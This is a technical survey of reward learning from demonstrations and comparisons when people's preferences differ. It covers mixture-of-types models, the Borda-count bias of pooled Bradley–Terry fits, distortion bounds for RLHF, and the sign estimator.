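# Unobserved Types in Reward Learning: Inferring Many Reward Functions from Mixed Demonstrators and Raters

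## Background: inferring rewards from choices when the choosers differ

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from records of their choices. It produces a reward function, which scores states, actions or responses by how much someone values them. (Economists call this a utility function.) Some of the records describe behaviour, such as the routes drivers took or the treatments doctors ordered, and the people whose behaviour is recorded are called demonstrators. The rest are judgments by raters, who compare two or more outputs of a system, usually a chatbot's answers, and say which is best.

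Most methods fit one reward function to everybody's data, as if one person had supplied it all. This pooled model is a reasonable starting point when people want roughly the same thing. When they want different things and the data don't record who wants what, the fitted function may describe none of them. Economists encountered this problem decades earlier in data on jobs and purchases. They use the term "unobserved heterogeneity" for lasting differences between people that affect their choices but are missing from the data. A common way to handle it is to assume that people belong to a number of unobserved types, each with its own reward function, and to infer each person's type from their choices.

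### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The standard description of someone acting over time is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for where that action leads, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that machine learners use "policy" for this decision rule, while economists ordinarily use it for a tax or a regulation.

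Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for the policy that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from recorded behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into congested motorway traffic. An engineer could write the reward by hand, giving +1 for an action that narrows the speed gap to the neighbouring car and −1 for one that widens it. But this reward ignores the distance to the car behind, and each added consideration requires more tuning. IRL starts from trajectories, the sequences of states and actions of drivers who have already made the merge, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. Analysts often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features (speed, distance, comfort), so they only need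 to find the weights. The method also works at large scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any data because it makes every policy optimal. Each IRL method therefore has to add an assumption that selects one reward from the many that fit.

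There is a second difficulty, and it bears directly on differences between people. In an MDP the best policy generally takes one action in each state, every time, whereas real people in the same recorded state do different things. The economists' repair, which Rawat and Rust trace to John Rust's work of the 1980s on dynamic choice and Daniel McFadden's earlier work on single choices, is to suppose that the person sees something the analyst does not. Each action carries a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$, and the person takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing well afterwards. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, averaging over them gives the softmax choice rule:

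$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Better actions are more likely, but every action has a nonzero probability. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the probability concentrates on the best action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is the multinomial logit model McFadden introduced in the 1970s.

Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula by assuming that the agent earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading out its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that when the two models' scales match, the same reward produces the same $Q$, policy and distribution of observable behaviour in both. No amount of such data can therefore show whether a person's choices vary because of private circumstances or because the person likes variety.

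The standard model redraws the shocks at every decision, independently of the past, so they can explain why a driver brakes early today and late tomorrow, but not why she brakes early all year while her neighbour never does. A pooled model treats that lasting difference as extra randomness in the choices of an average driver, who may not match any real driver.

### Inferring a reward function from comparisons

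When there are only two options and no future to plan for, the softmax rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Write $u(a)$ for the reward of option $a$. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[u(a)-u(b)]}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either option. The rater chooses the better option 73% of the time when its reward is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

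Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots using rewards inferred from people's choices. Developers collect raters' comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

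Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. As Kallus (2025) sets out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, the best policy under the usual penalty is the starting policy multiplied by an exponential of the scaled reward. Solving this equation for the reward shows that, up to a constant for each prompt, a response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this log ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes DPO as implicit reward modelling.

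Methods that drop the reward model still assume a shared reward. Kallus interprets comparisons as noisy choices, where the noise represents individuals' idiosyncratic valuations around a common mean. Kang likewise describes IRL data as coming from "a single expert policy". Both simplifications are conventional and harmless for many purposes, but they cannot represent two groups of people who want opposite things.

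### The econometric idea of an unobserved type

A mixture model makes room for them. Suppose there are $K$ types, each with its own reward function and hence its own policy $\pi_k$. The analyst has panel data, meaning several choices linked to each person, but no record of anyone's type. The likelihood of the whole panel is

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\pi_k(a_{it}\,|\,s_{it})$$

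Here $i$ runs over the $N$ people and $t$ over the $T_i$ choices that person $i$ made. The symbol $a_{it}$ stands for the action that person $i$ took on occasion $t$, and $s_{it}$ for the state in which they took it. The share of type $k$ in the population is $\alpha_k$; the shares are positive and add up to one. For a rater, $s_{it}$ is the prompt with its two candidate responses, $a_{it}$ is the one the rater preferred, and $\pi_k$ is the Bradley–Terry probability under type $k$'s rewards. (The transition probabilities of the MDP drop out so long as they are the same for every type.)

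The inner product is the probability of everything person $i$ did, supposing that they belong to type $k$. Because each person's type is unobserved, the sum averages this probability over the types, weighted by their shares, and the outer product multiplies the results across people. With $K=1$, the expression reduces to the pooled likelihood that Rawat and Rust give as standard. The shares and all $K$ reward functions have to be estimated together, commonly with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing each person's type and refitting each type's rewards.

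The sum over types stands outside the product over a person's choices because each person keeps one type throughout. This lets the model combine all of a person's choices as evidence about their type. Suppose cautious and hurried drivers are equally common at the motorway merge, and brake with probability 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Seeing a driver brake once raises the probability that they are cautious from 50% to 70%, and seeing them brake five times in a row raises it to nearly 99%. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026), a recent econometrics paper, applies the same structure to markets with several competing firms. Each market draws its type once at the start and keeps it for the whole sample.

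### Discrete types or continuous tastes

Types can be a convenient approximation even if people do not come in a handful of kinds. In *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, Singer and Heckman (1984) studied durations, such as how long people stay unemployed. Analysts at the time assumed a convenient distribution for the unobserved differences between workers, and Singer and Heckman found that the estimates of interest were very sensitive to which distribution they picked. Their alternative estimates the distribution from the data. On a sample of unemployed workers, it gave estimates in line with the standard theory of job search, while the conventional estimators did not. *Estimating a Semi-Parametric Duration Model without Specifying Heterogeneity* explains that, in practice, they approximate the unknown distribution with a discrete mixture,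 which is a few points with a weight on each. Those points look exactly like types, but the method does not require each one to correspond to a real group of people.

*Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Censored Duration Models* (2026) still starts from a mixture of two points, which has no heterogeneity if the points coincide or one has zero weight. It describes a smooth gamma distribution as the common alternative.

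Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, modelled schooling, work and choice of occupation using eleven years of observations on young American men. They assumed that the men belonged to a few unobserved types, which differed in their abilities at the time of the first decision. The model fitted the observed careers and wages very well and made reasonable forecasts of later ones. This fit supports the model as a whole, but it does not show that the types are distinct kinds of people. A population whose abilities vary continuously could produce data that a few types fit nearly as well.

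The main continuous alternative is the mixed logit model. Each person has their own weights on the features of an option, drawn from a continuous distribution over the population, and an integral over that distribution replaces the sum over types. In a random-utility model, people pick the option with the highest reward plus noise. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model as closely as desired. Mixed logit also allows the unobserved factors behind a person's choices to correlate over time, which plain logit does not, as Train notes in a textbook chapter on the method. The integral usually has no closed form, so the analyst has to simulate it, which requires more computation.

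McFadden and Train's theorem establishes that a suitable distribution of tastes exists, but not whether a given dataset can reveal it. Recovering that distribution is hard enough in dynamic models that estimation typically restricts the values the heterogeneity can take, according to Bunting (2022), *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*. The paper gives conditions under which continuous differences can be recovered without a long panel. The choice between discrete types and a continuum also has practical consequences for reward learning. A developer can inspect four reward functions, or train a policy for each, but can hardly do that with a continuum. However, if raters' tastes vary continuously, dividing them into four types gives a rater near the edge of a type a reward function that fits poorly.

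### From economics to preference data

Most of the econometric vocabulary has a direct counterpart in machine learning.

| Economics | Learning from demonstrations | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or decision maker | Demonstrator, often "expert" | Rater, often "annotator" |
| Preference parameters, utility | Reward function | Reward function, fitted as a reward model |
| Conditional choice probability | Policy | Probability of preferring one response |
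| Multinomial logit | Softmax rule | Bradley–Terry model |
| Choice-specific value | $Q(s,a)$ | Reward of a response |
| Panel data | Trajectories linked to a demonstrator | Labels linked to a rater |

Economics and reward learning differ more in their purposes than in their formulas. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars under a very high purchase tax to predict what would happen under a lower one. Researchers with that aim can add up each type's response, weighted by its share of the population, without learning which household belongs to which type. A chatbot has to respond to individual users, so its developers must either infer which type is asking or choose one policy for all types. Choosing one policy raises the question of whose reward counts, which researchers forecasting car sales can avoid.

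The data also differ, and this difference matters most. Keane and Wolpin could follow the same men for over a decade. Preference datasets often don't record which labels came from the same person. Even when they do, a rater may have supplied only a few labels. *MixDPO* (2026) compares three datasets of chatbot comparisons. PRISM covers more than 1,500 annotators, with their demographic attributes and value profiles, and Community Alignment covers 3,196. Anthropic HH, from the AI company Anthropic, was labelled by about 115 people, but the public release doesn't record who produced which label. With so few people, some must have labelled a great deal, so something like a panel once existed.

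When the data don't show which choices came from the same person, the sum over types in the mixture likelihood moves inside the product over choices, and each label is treated as a fresh draw from the population. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a model of this form, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which each preference pair has its own unobserved type and the share of each type varies with the prompt. "Type" here means a property of a single judgment rather than a lasting property of a person.

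### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a broader term, hidden context, for anything that affects a preference label but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's reward is $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, while the learned reward can depend only on $a$. Hidden context can include the rater's identity or mood, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following, and plain error. An unobserved type is therefore a special kind of hidden context that stays the same when the same person answers again.

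They give the example of an AI assistant that helps high school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

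Siththaranjan and colleagues suppose that 80% of users are high-income. If every user answers strictly by income, 80% of the anonymous answers go against the grant, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that one comparison gives other content a reward higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 units. A population of identical users, each with a mild preference of that size and some noise, would produce the same 80%. The two populations differ if the company asks every user twice and links each user's answers. In the divided population, 80% reject the grant both times and 20% choose it both times. Among the identical users, if the noise is independent, 64% reject it twice, 4% choose it twice and 32% give mixed answers. One extra linked answer per user is therefore enough to distinguish the populations, while no number of unlinked answers to that question would be.

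More elaborate statistics do not generally make up for not knowing who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without annotator information, no estimator in a broad class, including maximum likelihood, can consistently recover how much reward differences vary across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled fit recovers a ranking by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another option drawn at random. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

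The Anthropic HH dataset shows how easily missing records can be mistaken for agreement. *MixDPO* uses it as a "relatively preference homogeneous control case", but specifies that this refers to observable variation. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same dataset as an example of hidden context, because raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another, and a reward model trained on both parts is not given the standard behind each label. Low observable variation in HH is therefore weak evidence that its raters agree, since the dataset cannot show disagreement between them.

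Researchers who account for such differences disagree about whether to fit one corrected model for everyone, a fixed number of types, a number of types determined by the data, reward functions that switch within one person's behaviour, or a small shared basis of reward components that each rater weights differently. That choice reflects further disputes about whether types can be recovered from the data at all, how much disagreement would persist if the same people answered again, whether demographics explain it, and what a system should optimise once it has several reward functions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) puts the question of what a given kind of feedback can reveal about disagreement before the choice of a rule for aggregating it.

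## What a single reward function learns from a mixed population

The first argument for pooling is that most raters supply too few labels to fit a reward function for each of them. Even a developer who knew everyone's reward function might still have to release one policy, because the deployed system often can't tell which type of user is asking, and because it may be better to give everyone the same answer on questions of fact or safety.

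One policy needs one objective, and the usual choice is the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a reason for this choice beyond convenience. Adding a constant to all of one rater's rewards changes none of that rater's choices, so choice data can never reveal the constant. Under weak regularity conditions, the only way to combine people's rewards that ranks options the same way whatever the constants is a weighted sum, and equal weights give the average. (Max-min objectives, which serve the worst-off type, fail this test.)

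The pooled fit does sometimes rank options by average reward. A rater's reward for option $a$ is the population average $\bar u(a)$ plus a personal deviation $\epsilon(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward if the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution, given a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions meet. The difference between two options' deviations is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so raters choose the option with the higher average more than half the time.

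This result is reassuring if people differ in unsystematic ways, but differences between types are systematic. Under independence, a rater's unusual fondness for one short answer doesn't help us predict their view of the next, whereas knowing a rater's type does. Independent disagreement over $m$ options requires at least $2^m$ types, or more than a thousand for ten responses, so a population with three or four types cannot satisfy the theorem's independence assumption. The pooled ranking may still be correct, but this isn't guaranteed.

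### A ranking by win rate

What the pooled model estimates in general follows from a short calculation. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of the population's choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$, and let $D(b)$ be the probability that $b$ turns up as the other option. Maximum likelihood picks the fitted rewards $\hat u$ at which the likelihood stops improving, which requires, for every option $a$,

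$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_b D(b)\,p(a,b)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic curve. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, its average win rate. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. If $a$ has a higher fitted reward than $a'$, every term on the left is larger for $a$, so $a$ must also have the higher Borda count. The two orderings are therefore identical.

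Win rates contain little information about how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters choose without noise, the Borda count converts each rater's rewards to percentiles and averages them across raters. In their simulation, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option $a$ below 0.8 at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at $2a$ and the other half at 0. The average reward is always $a$, so the best option is 1. But its Borda count is only 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an option just under 0.8. The pooled model they trained on comparisons from this population followed the Borda count closely.

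Even when the majority favours the option with the higher average reward in every pair, the pooled model can provably still rank the option with the lower average reward higher in some pair. Such errors are therefore not always due to majorities outvoting minorities. Voting theorists have also long known that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

They also tested pooling on Anthropic HH, where half the labels favor the more helpful answer and half favor the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to extract harmful answers). The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the pooled model on 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model matched raters' choice of the more helpful answer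 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model. Pooling therefore produced a compromise that nobody chose, which works fairly well on ordinary requests but favors harmful answers to jailbreaks far more often than the harmlessness model does.

### Two populations with the same data

A two-type example, adapted from one that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use, shows how the pooled fit can get even the sign wrong. Measure an option's reward against an alternative worth zero to everyone. For 70% of people the option is worth +1, and for the other 30% it is worth −3. Under the Bradley–Terry model the option wins with probability

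$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-3)\approx 0.7(0.731)+0.3(0.047)\approx 0.526$$

The pooled model therefore assigns it a reward of $\log(0.526/0.474)$, or about +0.10. The true average is $0.7-0.9=-0.2$. A stronger objection from the 30% minority would barely change the fit, because they already reject the option 95% of the time at −3. If they valued it at minus a million, the fitted reward would still be about +0.05.

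As in the Pell Grant example, a uniform population would produce the same anonymous data as the divided one, here if everyone valued the option at +0.10. The option makes the divided population worse off on average and the uniform one better off, so no algorithm can rank it correctly for both, however much of this data it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this impossibility for raters who choose without noise, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends it to any continuous model of choice. One of its proofs starts from an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward of each option stays the same, but the comparisons approach 50/50 as $\gamma$ grows. An algorithm that worked for all such populations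 would have to find the best option from data that contain almost no information about it.

The impossibility holds when tastes in the population could vary in any way. A developer who assumes something about how they vary can do better. The sign estimator, for instance, relies on the assumption that tastes vary symmetrically around the average.

### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues also work out how much influence each person has on the pooled fit. Suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features, that person $i$ has weights $\theta_i$, and that $X$ is the difference between two options' features. If $X$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ are proportional to

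$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[w(\theta_i)\,\theta_i\big],\qquad w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\theta)\,(1-\sigma(X^\top\theta))\big]$$

The average reward would use the plain mean of the $\theta_i$, but the pooled fit multiplies each person's weights by $w$, the average variance of their choices. The variance is 0.25 for a comparison on which a rater is evenly split and less than 0.05 for one on which the rater is 95% sure, so decisive people count for less than undecided ones.

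Aouad and colleagues go further and say that, in the limit, the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences, but their formula supports a milder conclusion. For very strong preferences, $w$ shrinks in inverse proportion to strength, so $w(\theta)\theta$ levels off instead of falling to zero. In the example above, the objectors' influence likewise stopped growing but did not disappear.

Whether this discounting is a mistake depends on what a large reward means. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a rater's preference from how consistently they choose. A careful rater with a mild preference and a hurried rater with a strong one can produce the same choices, and the model will give them the same reward function. Averaging such rewards gives extra weight to careful raters, whose preferences aren't necessarily stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people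 with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. These are reasons for some discounting, although a developer would presumably want to choose the amount.

To estimate the size of the bias, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", simulated people built from long surveys of real ones. They prompted a language model with each person's survey answers and recorded the model's probability of preferring one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The pooled weights pointed about 63° away from the true average weights, but the two sets of weights ranked the responses differently in only about 12% of pairs. The 12% figure is more useful because many of the 2,880 features hardly matter for real responses. Both figures include ordinary sampling error, and simulated people may differ less from one another than real people do.

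### The choice of comparisons changes the ranking

The Borda count depends on $D$, the mix of options the developer shows to raters. In a mixed population, $D$ can change the ranking even with unlimited data. If everyone had the same reward function, $D$ would affect only how quickly the fit improved with more data.

A Bradley–Terry model can match a set of win rates only if their log-odds add up, meaning that the log-odds of $a$ over $c$ equal those of $a$ over $b$ plus those of $b$ over $c$. Win rates from a mixture of types generally don't meet this condition. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit then settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates. Closeness here is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, with each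 pair weighted by how often raters compare it. This weighting makes the fit more accurate for frequently compared pairs by making it less accurate for rare ones.

An example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has two equally common types and three responses:

| | Type A | Type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

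Response 2 has the highest average. Suppose the developer samples responses 1 and 2 equally often. The pooled model ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, but ranks response 1 first when that share is 4%. Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied head to head (49.8% to 50.2%), so the ranking depends on how well each does against response 3, and response 1 does better.

The third response can also open a clear gap between the other two. If both types value response 3 at 2 instead, and the developer samples all three equally, response 1 has a Borda count of 0.62 and response 2 only 0.55. Response 2 would have come first without response 3, so adding a response that neither type likes best reverses the order of the other two.

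Win rates can also favour an option with a lower average reward. In the paper's summarisation example, one type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the values for long and short, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, but the medium one ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them. The example shows that such an inversion can happen, but the margin is too thin to suggest that it will usually be large.

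The same paper looks for these effects in US surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types and inferred each group's rewards from its answers. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The third answer won the Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the winner.

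They selected that question as an illustration, so the count across all 1,519 questions is more informative. Some change in the sampling altered the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. No change in the sampling altered the other 80% of rankings. Nobody in the surveys compared pairs of answers, so these figures come from applying the Borda formula to rewards inferred for party groups. They suggest the problem is fairly common, but give little idea of how often it occurs with chatbot responses.

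### How much average reward pooling can cost

A wrong ranking does little harm if the options are almost equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by distortion, which is the highest average reward any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average reward of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the value they could have had. They place all rewards between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[u(a)-u(b)])$, where $\beta$ controls how reliably choices follow rewards.

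With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many options. For RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting policy, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this expression.

| $\beta$ | Highest possible win rate | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
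|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pooling is nearly harmless when raters are so noisy that even their strongest preference shows up in only 73% of choices. It becomes riskier as raters become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a larger $\beta$ makes comparisons follow the order of a person's rewards more closely, until in the limit they no longer show how strong a preference is.

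The lower bound comes from a population of two groups. A small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and everything else slightly above 0. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that answers split evenly on every pair. The logistic curve is steepest near zero, so the majority's slight preferences shift the win rates more per unit of reward than the minority's strong one does. The special option therefore has the highest average reward, but because every pair splits evenly, no method can find it except by luck. If each person answers several questions, a method that uses the links between answers might escape this bound, but RLHF cannot.

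Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a distribution over responses that no other permitted distribution would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it does this without fitting a reward function. The guarantee still holds when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, whereas RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove this exponential growth using an example with three responses. Nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response that the starting policy almost never produces. The penalty keeps the final policy from producing it much either, which leaves the other two responses, and raters seldom compared those with each other. The fitted rewards rank these two in the wrong order, so the policy favors the one that only a tiny minority likes.

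Later work makes this result much less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting policy produces. They find that when RLHF uses clipped rewards, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta$ times a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch, apart from logarithmic factors, for a representative range of penalty strengths. With no mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. The guarantee is therefore better for developers who collect comparisons of their own starting model's responses than for those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses. This result also seems to be the best theoretical argument for pooling when people differ systematically, though being within a constant factor of the best guarantee can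 still mean a substantial loss when $\beta$ is large.

Public leaderboards have the same problem as reward models. Chatbot Arena ranked language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to votes from many kinds of users with different requests. Gölz and colleagues calculate that its top model could be about $\beta$ times less useful on average than another model on the list. They add that Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often, and that under some uneven pairings of this sort the gap can be arbitrarily large.

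Some groups can also fare badly even when the average result is good. Brodkey and colleagues note that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole and not the groups within it. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and measured the distortion for each group. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a policy that was given each person's group memberships.

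### Pooling demonstrations

Pooled IRL also matches averages of behaviour. The standard example is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a way to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Let $f(\tau)$ list the feature counts of a trajectory $\tau$, such as the number of times a driver passes on the left. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method looks for the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, on condition that its average feature counts equal those of the demonstrations. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting reward the "most non-committal" one that fits. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

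$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\{\theta^\top f(\tau)\}$$

Maximum likelihood fits the weights $\theta$ that define the reward. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), the gradient is the demonstrators' average feature counts minus the model's, so fitting stops when the two agree, even if no individual demonstrator resembles the average.

Suppose that each recorded trip contains five passes, half the drivers always pass on the left, and the other half always pass on the right. The features count left passes and right passes, and the average trip has 2.5 of each. The pooled model matches these averages by giving both sides the same reward, which makes every pass an independent coin flip. It then predicts that all five passes fall on the same side with probability $2\times(1/2)^5=1/16$, although this happens on every trip. It also predicts a split of two and three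 on 62.5% of trips, although no driver ever produces one.

The pooled model is good enough for some purposes. A traffic engineer can use it to predict correctly how many cars will use each side. But a car that drives according to the fitted reward will weave from side to side, which none of its demonstrators did.

An analyst who noticed this might add a feature that counts changes of side. The pooled model would then learn a heavy penalty for changing and reproduce the recorded trips almost perfectly. But the reward would still be wrong, because it would represent a lasting preference for one side as a dislike of switching. Economists call this the problem of distinguishing heterogeneity from state dependence, where a person's past choices change their later ones. If roadworks force a driver who prefers the left to pass once on the right, the pooled model predicts that the driver will stay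 on the right afterwards, but the real driver goes back to the left.

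## Keeping one model for everyone and correcting it

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward if there are no limits on how tastes vary. To keep one reward function without sorting raters into types, a developer can either assume something about how tastes vary or collect slightly more information with each choice.

### Following the majority

The sign estimator needs no extra data. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes vary symmetrically. For any two options, raters whose reward difference exceeds the average by some amount are as common as raters whose difference falls short of it by the same amount. The usual mixed logit model, with normally distributed tastes, meets this condition. A rater's view of one response can also predict their view of the next under this assumption, which the independence condition for the pooled model rules out.

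If tastes are symmetric, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average reward. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, and let $\delta$ be a random rater's deviation from this difference. Option $a$ wins with probability

$$g(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\sigma(\Delta+\delta)\big]$$

The logistic curve satisfies $\sigma(\delta)+\sigma(-\delta)=1$, and $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, so $g(0)=1/2$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, $g$ is too. Option $a$ therefore wins more than half its comparisons with $b$ exactly when $\Delta$ is positive.

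The proof needs the differences between options to be symmetric. Aouad and colleagues state the general assumption for each option separately, which isn't quite enough. Suppose three equally common types deviate from the average by 1, 0 and −1 on one option, and by 0, −1 and 1 on another. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but their differences are 1, 1 and −2. If the two options have the same average reward, the first still wins 53% of the time. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they assume that the whole vector of weights varies symmetrically, which is enough.

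The estimator picks the reward function whose ordering agrees with as many labels as possible. With $Y=1$ if the rater chose $a$ and $Y=0$ if they chose $b$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))\big]$$

This objective replaces cross-entropy, the loss that maximum likelihood minimises. Cross-entropy penalises a model for predicting a 60% win rate when the true rate is 90%, which is why the pooled fit trades errors on some pairs against errors on others. The sign estimator only has to predict which option the majority prefers in each pair. Under symmetry, the average reward does this correctly for every pair, so no such trade-off is needed.

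The ranking therefore no longer depends on how often raters see each pair, as long as they see all of them. Two equally common types are always symmetric, because their deviations from the average are equal and opposite. In the earlier example with two such types and three responses, the sign estimator would rank response 2 first given enough labels, however often response 3 appeared. But response 2 beats response 1 in only 50.2% of comparisons, so reliably distinguishing this from an even split takes more than 200,000 labels on that pair, unless labels on similar pairs help.

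Aouad and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the angle between the sign estimator's weights and the true average weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a typical estimator. However, earlier methods for populations this varied converge at rates like $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so they need an impractical amount of data when there are thousands of features. The sign estimator recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their length. The direction is enough to find the right family of policies, since changing the length has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

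Econometricians have used the same loss since the 1970s, when Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator. Kallus notes that Kim and Pollard established its $n^{-1/3}$ rate in 1990, also for weighted sums of features. He doubts that the approach can recover much more complex reward functions, because many of them rank every pair the same way but differ in the size of the gaps. A policy trained with a penalty depends on those gaps, so a correct ranking can still lead to the wrong policy.

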